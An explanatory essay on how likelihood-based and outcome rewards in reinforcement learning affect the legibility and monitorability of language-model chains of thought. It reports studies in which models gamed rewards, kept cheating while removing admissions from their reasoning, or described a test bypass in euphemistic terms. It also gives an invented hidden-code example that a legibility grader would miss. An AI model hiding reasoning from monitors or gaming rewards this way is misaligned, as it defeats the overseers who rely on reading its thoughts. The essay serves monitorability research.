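# Dense likelihood rewards and sparse outcome rewards: which presses harder on the legibility of reasoning?

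## Two rewards for a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before it gives its answer. On a maths problem, it may run to several hundred words of working, with wrong turns and corrections. As Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues note in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), ordinary training text rarely contains such working, so developers mostly teach it by reinforcement learning. The model writes many chains of thought, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and training then makes those with higher rewards more likely.

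One common rule gives a chain of thought a reward of 1 if the final answer after it is correct and 0 otherwise. Another gives a higher reward the more probable the chain of thought makes a text the developer already has, such as a reference answer or the next word of a document. Neither reward depends on whether a person can follow the reasoning. No published experiment appears to have directly measured which rule makes the reasoning less readable, with all else equal.

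The answer matters because people read a model's chain of thought to check what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading it for signs of an intent to misbehave, as one imperfect safeguard alongside others. The paper warns that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says such monitoring could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

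The opportunity seems to be shrinking. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's thoughts contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue as models become more capable. It is unclear how much of this comes from the reward. The same work found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's ability to shape its own thoughts on instruction. An earlier study, covered in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* in March 2026, found that training on correct answers reduced that ability more than tenfold. Control over thoughts is a different property from readability, but the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that the effect of even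 one reward is known.

### Probabilities of text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to raise the following sum over a very large body of text:

$$\sum_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. We use logarithms because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for anything longer than a phrase. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 1, 0.5, and 0.01 have log-probabilities of 0, −0.69, and −4.61.

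Developers score a known continuation by feeding the model the beginning and the continuation together, and a single pass through the network yields the probability of each token. To produce new text, a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Thoughts are produced this way, so sixteen runs on one prompt will usually give sixteen different thoughts.

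In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt or preceding context, $z$ is the thought, and $y^{\ast}$ is the target, the known text that the thought should help produce. The policy, $\pi(z \mid x)$, is the distribution over thoughts. The scorer, $\pi(y^{\ast} \mid x, z)$, is the model that assigns the target a probability after the thought. Often one network is both the policy and the scorer.

### The reward formulas

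Under an outcome reward the model writes a thought, goes on to write an answer $y$, and a program compares that answer with the target:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\,y = y^{\ast}\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Practical versions add details. For example, Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 when the program could not find an answer. The middle value rewards only the formatting that lets the program find the answer, not the clarity of the reasoning.

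Under a likelihood reward the model does not need to write an answer. The program attaches the target to the thought and reads off its log-probability:

$$R = \log \pi(y^{\ast} \mid x, z)$$

The likelihood reward measures how probable the target is after the thought. It doesn't measure the probability of the thought, so a thought full of words to which the model assigns low probability isn't penalized, provided it makes the target more probable.

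If "correct" means an exact match, the likelihood reward is the logarithm of the outcome reward's expected value, because a sampled answer earns the outcome reward with probability $\pi(y^{\ast} \mid x, z)$. The logarithm is an increasing function, so for a single prompt and a fixed scorer, both rewards rank thoughts in the same order, on average over the sampled answers. They differ in how far apart they score the thoughts and in how much each reward varies by chance. The relationship is less exact when a checker accepts several forms of an answer. For example, 0.5 may count as correct where the reference has 1/2, but the probability of writing 0.5 adds nothing to the likelihood reward.

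The choice of reward doesn't depend on the kind of data either. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied an outcome reward, which suits exam questions with correct answers, to next-token prediction on ordinary prose, which seems to suit a likelihood reward. Their model writes a thought about what comes next in a document, then makes a prediction, and earns 1 if the prediction matches the document and 0 if it does not.

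### From a reward to an update

A program cannot turn a word in a thought up or down by a small amount. It can only make thoughts that the model has already written more or less likely in future. Policy-gradient methods do this. The quantity to increase is the expected reward,

$$J = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, R(z)$$

and since the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, differentiating gives

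$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,R(z)\, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)\,\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,\nabla R(z)\,\big]$$

For each sampled thought, the first term moves the parameters in the direction that makes the thought's tokens more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward.

The second term arises because a likelihood reward depends on the model's own probabilities, which change with its parameters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues keep this term, which amounts to ordinary supervised training on the target with the thought in front of it. An outcome reward is 1 or 0 and has no such term. Instead, the model samples the answer as well as the thought, and the update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in both.

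Raw rewards make for noisy updates. If every thought on an easy prompt earns 1, the first term pushes all of them up, although none was better than the rest. The remedy relies on the fact that probabilities sum to one: subtracting from $R$ any number that does not depend on the thought leaves the average update unchanged. So the program samples a group of $G$ thoughts for the same prompt and replaces each reward with an advantage:

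$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward. A little algebra shows that this equals the thought's reward minus the mean reward of the other thoughts in the group. Thoughts that do better than their neighbours become more likely and the rest become less likely.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example with four thoughts whose rewards are −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. All four are negative, meaning that every thought made the prediction worse. The mean is −0.55, and the advantages are −0.33, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.33. If the thoughts start out equally likely at 0.25 each, one update moves them to about 0.21, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.29, and the expected reward rises from −0.550 to −0.528. Advantages only compare thoughts within a group, so the least harmful thought becomes more likely even though it made the prediction worse.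 Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this as correct behaviour because the expected reward rises, and they are right as far as optimisation is concerned.

### RLP's reward and training loop

RLP, short for Reinforcement Learning Pre-training, is NVIDIA's method for applying a likelihood reward to ordinary documents. The target is the next token, and the reward is

$$r = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

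The predictive gain is the log-probability of the true next token after the thought, minus the log-probability of the same token under $\bar{p}$, a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts it from the context alone. The gain is positive exactly when the model with the thought assigns the true token a higher probability than the copy does without one.

A single round of training goes as follows:

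1. The program takes 512 documents and picks one position at random in each. The text before that position is the context and the token at that position is the target.
2. The current model writes 16 thoughts for each context, each up to 2,048 tokens long. Its instructions are to think briefly about what should come next and then continue the text in the same style.
3. The same network scores the true next token after each thought. The copy scores that token once, with no thought. Subtraction gives 16 rewards per context.
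4. The program converts the rewards into advantages and updates the model so that the tokens of the better thoughts become more probable and the tokens of the worse ones less so. A clipping rule limits how much the update can gain from shifting any one token's probability.
5. The copy moves one thousandth of the way towards the current model.

Every token in a thought receives the same advantage. When a thought with one useful sentence and four useless ones is reinforced, all five become more likely. The update treats the reward as a constant, so RLP omits the supervised term that Kwiatkowski and colleagues keep. But the same network generates the thoughts and scores the targets, so making certain thoughts more likely still changes how the network scores what follows them. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran RLP with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

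The copy closes one thousandth of its gap to the model each round, so it takes roughly 700 rounds to absorb half of any lasting change. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose this lag deliberately, arguing that a frozen copy would become too weak a comparison as training went on, while a copy that kept pace with the model would shrink the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

That argument has a gap, because the copy's score is the same for all 16 thoughts on a given context and drops out when the program subtracts the group mean. The published algorithm therefore produces the same advantages as the plain likelihood reward, and the copy has no effect on the update. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried four rates for the copy and got overall accuracies between 38.82% and 39.54%, with the best at the rate they adopted. Unless their code does something that the published algorithm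 leaves out, a spread that small is probably variation between runs. Because the copy's score cancels, findings about RLP's predictive gain and findings about plain log-probability rewards concern the same pressure on the thought, even if the experiments differ in other ways. The cancellation also means that RLP's updates never compare writing a thought with writing none.

### One thought under each rule

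Suppose the model gives a target a probability of 0.2 with no thought and 0.5 with a particular thought. Suppose RLP's copy also gives the target a probability of 0.2.

| Rule | With no thought | With the thought |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Likelihood reward | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| Predictive gain | 0 | ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 = 0.92 |

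If this thought is in a group of two with a useless one that leaves the probability at 0.2, each thought's advantage is its own reward minus the other's. Under either the likelihood reward or the predictive gain, the useful thought's advantage is +0.92 every time.

Under the outcome reward, the result depends on the sampled answers. With probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the useful thought leads to a correct answer and the useless one to a wrong answer, which gives the useful thought an advantage of +1. The reverse happens with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the update then favours the useless thought. In the remaining half of cases, both answers are right or both are wrong, and nothing changes. The average advantage is 0.3, the difference between the two thoughts' probabilities of leading to a correct answer, 0.5 and 0.2. Both rules favour the useful thought on average, but the outcome reward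 does so less consistently.

### No term for readability

If the useful thought in that example were replaced with a string of unrelated syllables that also raised the target's probability to 0.5, every number in the table would stay the same. Both formulas depend on the thought only through its effect on the target, so they assign equal value to thoughts with the same effect, whether or not a person could understand them.

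Neither reward directly measures whether the reasoning is sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school maths problems often follow invalid working, and more often when the problems are harder. An outcome reward would give such working the maximum score. A likelihood reward would also score it highly if it made the right answer probable.

This indifference is useful to anyone who wants to read a model's thoughts. The same paper attributes to Korbak and colleagues, and to Shah and Dragan (2026), the view that a thought is worth reading because training made it useful for the answer and did not make it look a particular way. Both rewards meet that condition. Rewards that grade the text itself can make thoughts misleading. In work by Baker and colleagues (2025) that the paper cites, penalising bad reasoning during training produced models that still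 cheated but wrote harmless-looking thoughts. OpenAI has also accidentally graded thoughts during reinforcement learning. It concluded that substantial harm to monitoring was unlikely, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* accepted most but not all of that reassurance.

Training can reward monitorability without relying on a reader's verdict on the text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) rewards thoughts for being informative about the model's own output, and reports that this restored some monitorability in three models whose thoughts had become harder to monitor. The reward is similar to the predictive gain, but uses the model's output in place of a known text. This difference matters because monitoring is meant to reveal what the model will do, while the likelihood reward measures only how much a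 thought helps predict a text someone else wrote.

Thoughts can stay readable under a reward that ignores readability. Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen thoughts from RLP and found them grammatical and relevant. One, written partway through a news item about a school ornament competition, begins "The article is outlining contest logistics", followed by a guess that the next sentence will add a detail such as a prize. They credit the reward with suppressing unproductive text. Their reading can't support that claim, because they had no outcome-trained model for comparison and the reward does not measure grammar. The starting model already wrote grammatical English, and the training may not have changed that.

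Any difference in how the two rewards affect legibility must therefore be indirect. A graded reward on every thought may influence wording more steadily than an occasional reward of 0 or 1. It may also shorten thoughts until there is little left to read. One form of training may move the model further than the other from the language it learned in pretraining. A network that scores its own thoughts may come to rely on wording that people can't understand. A reward that is sensitive to small changes in probability may favour thoughts that carry hidden information about the target.

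## What it means for reasoning to lose legibility

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) define a thought as legible if a person with the same language skills as the user can follow it. By this definition, a confused or mistaken thought is still legible if the reader can follow it.

Reasoning can become hard to read in several ways, and a reward that encourages one of them may have no effect on another. Suppose a model has to say when a train arrives if it leaves at three and takes two hours. "It leaves at 3 and takes 2 hours, so it arrives at 5" is a legible thought. Here are four invented replacements:

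- Garbled or mixed-language text: "leave 三点 plusso trip 2 arriv wherefor 5".
- Ordinary words with shifted meanings: "Lantern 3, orchard 2, so harbour 5." During training, the model has come to use "lantern" for departure, "orchard" for the journey and "harbour" for arrival.
- Fluent text that carries a hidden code: "Fog is likely. Inland areas stay dry. Visibility improves later. Evening will be clear." The first letters spell "five".
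- Almost no text: "5."

The garbled thought is obviously unreadable. Shifted meanings are harder to spot, especially if the grammar is intact and only a few words have changed meaning. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, describes how o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, typically thinks about hard science questions. Its thoughts start out odd but readable and soon include phrases like "vantage parted illusions". All three words are English, but it is unclear whether they have taken on new meanings or have no meaning here.

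The hidden code looks like a weather forecast, so a reader may not suspect that it contains an answer. The last thought, "5.", is easy to read but contains no reasoning. Emmons and colleagues score that failure separately from legibility, as a lack of coverage. A thought has full coverage if it contains every step a person would need to reach the answer, so even a thought in a language the user can't read may have it. Very short thoughts matter here because Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that thoughts on tasks with long answers shrink to about 10 tokens under likelihood rewards.

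### Measuring the loss

The four practical measures of legibility are a grade from a person or a model, the probability of the thought under the original model, another reader's success in using the thought, and length. The table gives the expected result for each kind of failure, inferred from how the measures work, not from experiments.

| Failure | Grade for legibility | Probability under the original model | Another reader's success | Length |
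|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled or mixed-language text | Low | Low | Usually poor | No signal |
| Shifted meanings | May stay high if the grammar holds | Low at first, then recovers | Poor, unless the reader has learned the new meanings | No signal |
| Hidden code | High | Barely changes | Poor, unless the reader knows the code | No signal |
| Almost no text | High | Often high | Good if the thought states the answer | Low |

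Emmons and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score the legibility of each thought from 0 to 4. Gibberish or text in the wrong language gets 0, a thought with some understandable parts gets 2, and one that is easy to follow throughout gets 4. To check the grader, they damaged clear thoughts, for example by encoding the text, rewriting it in a fictional language, or swapping in random words while keeping the grammar. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%. When they deleted reasoning steps instead, coverage fell but legibility often stayed high.

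The grader can therefore recognise damage that a researcher thought to inflict. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have anticipated every way a model could produce unreadable thoughts, and they did not design the test to catch hidden codes. The grader would presumably give the weather forecast above full marks for legibility. The forecast would score poorly on coverage because it contains no arithmetic, but a code hidden in the wording of otherwise relevant reasoning would not lower that score. Human graders fit the definition better than a model does, but they are slow and would miss the same codes.

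The probability measure needs no judgement about meaning. It is the average log-probability of the thought's tokens under a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_t \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of tokens in the thought. Garbled text gets a low average because the reference model usually assigns the next fragment a low probability. Correct but unusual notation can also get a low average, while a sentence repeated fifty times gets a high one because the later copies are easy to predict. Similarly, the reference model gives "lantern" in its shifted meaning a low probability at first, but can predict it from context after several uses. A code that carries information through the choice between equally natural phrasings hardly changes the average.

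A third approach is to give the thought to another reader and see whether it helps them. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ask whether a weaker model can follow a stronger model's reasoning. This matters in practice, according to their abstract, because developers on a budget may come to rely on weak monitors. But if a thought ends with the answer, the reader only has to copy it. A capable reader may also solve the problem whatever the thought contains, so the test needs a comparison with the same reader working alone. And an AI reader's success doesn't establish that a person could have followed the text.

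The length of a chain of thought is useful only for detecting missing reasoning. A long chain can be filler, and a short one can be complete if the question is easy.

### Legibility and faithfulness

A thought is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. A thought can be legible without being faithful. For example, a model might adopt an answer hinted at in the prompt, then write a clear derivation that never mentions the hint. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation.

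Researchers use proxies for legibility. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses causal importance, which is whether the answer depends causally on the reasoning, and verifiability, which is whether the steps are explicit and reliable enough to lead an outside verifier to the same answer. Across 40 text puzzles, causal importance declined on 19 and verifiability on 17 during training with outcome rewards. Both measures improved during outcome training when supervised learning came first.

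A thought can stop influencing the answer and still be in perfect English, so the causal result isn't about wording. Verifiability is closer to legibility because a verifier has to understand the steps, but it also falls when the model leaves steps out. Much of the evidence about outcome rewards likewise concerns how informative thoughts are, and legibility explains at most part of it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

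The clearest early case of illegibility under an outcome reward is R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, January 2025). It started from a pretrained model and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The reward gave equal weight to correct answers and to enclosing the thought in the required tags. The developers skipped supervised fine-tuning on worked examples because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

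On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its thoughts grew much longer, and the developers eventually raised the length limit to 65,536 tokens. They also reported that the thoughts were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which they attributed to pretraining on several languages, mainly those two. The reward did not favor staying in one language, so the mixing could have developed without being useful.

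For the successor, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

This made the thoughts more readable and slightly reduced performance. Adding any second objective would be expected to reduce performance, since some updates then improve the language score instead of accuracy, so the drop alone doesn't show that the mixed language had been helping the model to reason. The formula counts words regardless of their meaning, so "Lantern 3, orchard 2, so harbour 5" would get close to the maximum score.

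R1's readability also came from fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, when DeepSeek-AI trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero's own thoughts after filtering and correction by human annotators. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the language reward.

### A study of 14 models, and a correction

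In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) looked for the same problem in 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning, but wrote their final responses in fluent language. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was notably more legible. Among models with the same kind of training, the larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility fell as questions became harder.

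Jose also cut off the models' reasoning once it passed a threshold of illegibility and had them answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the unreadable parts contributed to the answers. However, the cut also removed any readable reasoning that would have come later, so the drop may not be due to the unreadable parts alone.

The results for R1 turned out to have a more basic problem. From the published code, nostalgebraist worked out how Jose had graded that model. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA Diamond, without the multiple-choice options, three times each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored the thoughts, with higher scores for less legible text. R1 averaged 4.30. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code and a different company hosting the model:

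| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Thoughts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No thought from the second host scored above 5. Only three scored 5, and GPT-4o criticized those for things like repetition and chemical notation. R1 was also more accurate on the second host, which suggests that the first host had been running it badly. The accuracy gap was largest on the questions with the worst original thoughts, where R1 was wrong 78% of the time on the first host and 48% on the second.

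In the discussion below the note, Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. Jose still considers the truncation result interesting and suspects, without much confidence, that the Qwen results depend less on the host. On the accuracy figures, Jose fairly pointed out that unreadable reasoning may help a model compared with no reasoning, even if readable reasoning would help it more.

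Emmons and colleagues had already found R1 easy to read. Their grader gave it 99.2% for legibility on difficult questions, and four other models scored between 97.3% and 99.9%. They graded only thoughts that led to correct answers, which could hide some illegibility and would have excluded most of Jose's worst examples. Even so, their results and the rerun together make repeated claims that R1's thoughts are garbled hard to sustain. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports that illegible reasoning is difficult to reproduce in open models and that model graders are limited in what they can detect.

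R1-Zero is the stronger case. The rerun did not include it, and DeepSeek-AI's own description of R1-Zero's thoughts doesn't depend on an outside host or on GPT-4o's scores.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides the drop in incriminating content already mentioned, OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its thoughts. Neither finding is about legibility. The overview reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text.

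OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests without pressure to evade monitoring, in which a second model read Astra's thoughts from a task and answered a question about what Astra had done. Most of the decline came from shorter thoughts that left out or weakened the relevant evidence, though Astra also produced empty or nearly empty thoughts more often. When OpenAI compared thoughts of similar length, much of the gap disappeared among the longer ones.

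Two tests remained worse even with long thoughts, one on health questions accompanied by a patient's opinion and the other on destructive actions. This is a problem of faithfulness, because OpenAI's changes to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its thoughts looked independent of those changes.

OpenAI uses the word "legible" about a set of impossible coding tasks, where a model can succeed only by cheating. Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more often said openly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible", though it attributes most of the gap on those tasks to where the monitor set the boundary between suspicious and innocent behaviour. A programmer could understand a sentence about modularisation, but here it is a euphemism for bypassing the constraint. So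 the reported decline is mainly about missing reasoning, with some loss of faithfulness and very little loss of legibility in the sense used here.

Its causes are uncertain. OpenAI suggests that Astra has less need to write its reasoning down, and found that it can do many more tasks with no thought at all. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. Several experts told Fortune they worried mainly about the precedent for other companies, not necessarily about Astra's own thoughts. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its thoughts, but that statement doesn't cover the shorter thoughts.

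### Penalties on the answer that change the thought

Developers often train models for more than correctness. They may also penalise answers that look unsafe or use certain words, without applying the penalty to the chain of thought, so that it stays honest. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty can still affect the chain of thought.

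They identify two routes. One network writes both the thought and the answer, so a habit it learns for answers may carry over to thoughts. The other route runs through the policy-gradient update, which multiplies the terms for the thought $z$ and the sampled answer $y$ by the same total reward:

$$\Delta\theta \propto (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{penalty}})\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

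If a thought that avoids a word tends to precede an answer that avoids it, that thought receives a higher reward on average and becomes more likely. In a discussion included in the same group's earlier research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, one of the researchers proposes leaving $r_{\text{penalty}}$ out of the term for the thought and keeping it in the term for the answer. This stops the penalty from reinforcing the thought directly, but training on the answer could still change the thought because the same network produces both. The later paper tested one remedy for each of these two effects and reports that the remedies improved the balance between monitorability and task performance.

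The experiments in the note used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a puzzle about islands in a grid. The researchers changed the correct answer so that the model could not pass by solving the puzzle honestly. It had to read the answer from a file or alter the program that checked it. They then penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the model's explanations. The phrase almost disappeared from its thoughts as well, typically replaced by "answer", but the model kept reading the answer from the file.

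Deleting one phrase is a crude change, so the researchers also used a judge model to penalize explanations that admitted to reading the file. Admissions in the thoughts became rarer, and the pass rate was 82.6%, compared with 93.8% without the penalty. A longer run reached 87% with still fewer admissions. A commenter objected that the cheat needed little or no reasoning and that the penalty came close to a direct instruction to hide it. Both objections seem right, and they limit what the result implies for tasks that require long reasoning.

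The altered thoughts were still in plain English. Another commenter distinguished thoughts that omit something from thoughts that encode it, and the experiments demonstrate only omission. The added penalty caused this, not the 0-or-1 reward for correctness. A likelihood reward involves no sampled answer to penalise, but a developer who later trained the same model with such a penalty would face the same problem.

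### Rewards for the wrong thing

A reward can also make thoughts uninformative with no penalty at all, simply by rewarding something other than what the prompt asks for. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point. One model in each pair received a reward that matched the instructions and the other received a faulty one. They used three starting models and three tasks:

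| Task | Instruction | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | 1 for exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Score two responses that people liked equally | Higher for favouring the response from Google's Gemini |
| Coding | Solve the problem | 1 for passing some tests but not all |

By the end of training, models with the faulty reward exploited it in 87% of cases on average, while the comparison models showed the same behaviour in 5%. A monitor given both the prompt and the thought flagged only 18% of the exploits. On the length task, models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words, though their thoughts mainly discussed staying within the limit. On the coding task, the thoughts in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

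Yan and Hewitt also gave these thoughts to the original model, which had never seen the faulty reward. On the length task, the thoughts often listed many topics to cover. After these lists, the original model exceeded the limit about as often as after thoughts that openly stated the aim of writing too much. A plan can therefore pass from one model to another in ordinary words without alerting a monitor, so another model's success in using a thought may not show that the thought is legible.

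The same work offers a remedy in which a language model compares high-reward and low-reward outputs and describes what the reward seems to favour. Training with that description in half of the prompts teaches the model to mention the aim in its reasoning. The monitor then caught 85% of the exploits, although on the judging task it also flagged more models that had learned the right behaviour.

The judging task used a graded reward, which rose as the model's scores approached the biased split, and the monitor did worst on that task on average. So the problem evidently doesn't require a 0-or-1 reward. A likelihood reward would probably have a version of it too, because if the reference text is wrong, training favours thoughts that make the wrong text more probable.

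### Other explanations for illegible thoughts

R1-Zero shows that a model trained with an outcome reward can produce mixed-language, hard-to-read thoughts. It doesn't show that a likelihood reward would have produced fewer, and comparing existing models can't settle the question. Claude and R1-Zero, for example, differ in pretraining data, size, and what their developers did before and after reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has not published a full training recipe. Even for R1, whose developers disclosed a good deal, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes that the data for one stage of reinforcement learning is unknown.

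The effect of the reward is also hard to separate from the effects of model size and training length. Jose's larger models were less legible, but a larger model may also discover strategies that a smaller one does not. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, whereas Yan and Hewitt stopped after 120 to 800, once the reward had levelled off. A run that short might end before the model's wording had time to change, so readable thoughts in it are weak evidence about a longer run.

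Some garbled text may come from the sampling settings rather than from training. Raising the temperature, one such setting, makes improbable tokens more likely. DeepSeek-AI lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning because higher values produced incoherent text, and Jose recalled seeing fewer illegible thoughts at low temperatures. A fair comparison of rewards would have to hold temperature fixed, along with the hosting software, which caused misleading results in the original study of R1.

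## Reward density and the pressure on wording

Papers on training methods usually call likelihood rewards dense and outcome rewards sparse. Density is the most obvious reason to expect them to affect wording differently, since a finer reward may respond to finer differences between thoughts. But researchers use the word for at least four properties:

- The reward can take any value in a range, whereas an outcome reward is only 0 or 1.
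- One document supplies rewards at many positions.
- Different parts of the same thought receive different amounts of credit.
- The reward is the logarithm of a probability, which magnifies differences between small probabilities.

A method can have some of these properties and lack the rest, and they don't all affect wording in the same way.

### Graded rewards without a logarithm

VeriFree, a method by Zhou and colleagues, has a graded reward and none of the other three properties. As Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe it, the reward is simply the probability of the target after the thought:

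$$R = \pi(y^{\ast} \mid x, z) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}[\,y = y^{\ast}\,]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average outcome reward over all the answers the model might sample after that thought. If "correct" means an exact match, VeriFree therefore pushes the model in the same direction as an outcome reward on average, without the luck involved in drawing a single answer. Writing $p(z)$ for the probability of the target after thought $z$, the variance of the outcome reward splits into two parts:

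$$\mathrm{Var}(R_{\text{outcome}}) = \mathrm{Var}_z[\,p(z)\,] + \mathbb{E}_z[\,p(z)(1 - p(z))\,]$$

Part of the outcome reward's variance comes from differences between thoughts, and the rest comes from chance in sampling the answer. VeriFree removes the part due to chance. Suppose thoughts on some question lead to the right answer with probability 0.8 on average, and this probability varies between thoughts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome reward then has a variance of 0.16, of which 0.15 comes from chance in the answer and only 0.01 from differences between thoughts.

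The reduction in noise is much smaller when thoughts end by stating an answer. The model will nearly always repeat that answer, so $p(z)$ is close to 0 or 1 and sampling the answer adds little noise. On long worked solutions, VeriFree's reward may therefore be almost as coarse as an outcome reward.

### Rewards at many positions

Dong and colleagues developed Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which applies an outcome reward to next-token prediction. It gives rewards at many positions, but each reward is all or nothing. The model may predict one token or several, and earns 1 only if its prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token. Dong and colleagues trained on 256 contexts per step for 1,000 steps, all from 4,428 competition problems and their solutions, so a typical document supplied dozens of contexts. They used a small model to identify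 and skip positions where the next token was easy to predict.

RLP, an NVIDIA method, applies a likelihood reward to next-token prediction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call this reward dense because it can be computed at every position, but in their experiments they picked one random token per document. One set of runs used 170 million input tokens over 200 rounds of 512 documents, so only about 100,000 tokens, or roughly one in 1,700, earned a reward. Each thought also received only a single number as its reward. When they compared RLP with RPT on the same number of input tokens, RPT had substantially more rewarded positions, even though its reward is supposedly sparse.

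More positions mean more thoughts and updates per document, but they don't make the reward more sensitive to how a particular thought is worded.

### What the logarithm changes

Rewarding the target's log-probability instead of its probability makes little difference when the target is likely. Raising the probability from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.01 to the probability and about 0.01 to its logarithm. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 also adds 0.01 to the probability, but adds 0.69 to the logarithm. A log-probability reward is therefore far more sensitive than a probability reward to wording on hard questions, where the target is unlikely.

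A log-probability reward is sensitive to small effects spread over a long target. If a phrasing makes each of 200 tokens 1% more probable, the log-probability of the whole target rises by about 2, even though the probability of producing it exactly remains tiny. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that VeriFree, which rewards the probability itself, learned almost nothing on long mathematical proofs for this reason, while log-probability rewards matched ordinary supervised training. Because of this sensitivity, a thought could earn reward for helping the model match the style of the reference text, even if the thought contains no reasoning.

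The logarithm also favours caution. Suppose one style of thought always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, while another gives it 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half. The average probability is 0.5 for both, so VeriFree and an outcome reward score them equally on average. The average log-probabilities are −0.69 and −2.31, so a log-probability reward favours the cautious style.

Results from Kwiatkowski and colleagues fit this. They trained a small Llama model on competition maths and sampled its answers at random. It was right 41.4% of the time when trained with either the outcome reward or VeriFree, and 34.7% with the log-probability reward. When the model always gave its most likely answer, all three rewards led to scores between 42.7% and 44.2%. The log-probability reward had apparently taught the model to spread probability across more answers. Early in training on maths,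 thoughts also became shorter under this reward but not under VeriFree. Grading can't explain these differences between VeriFree and the log-probability reward, because both are graded.

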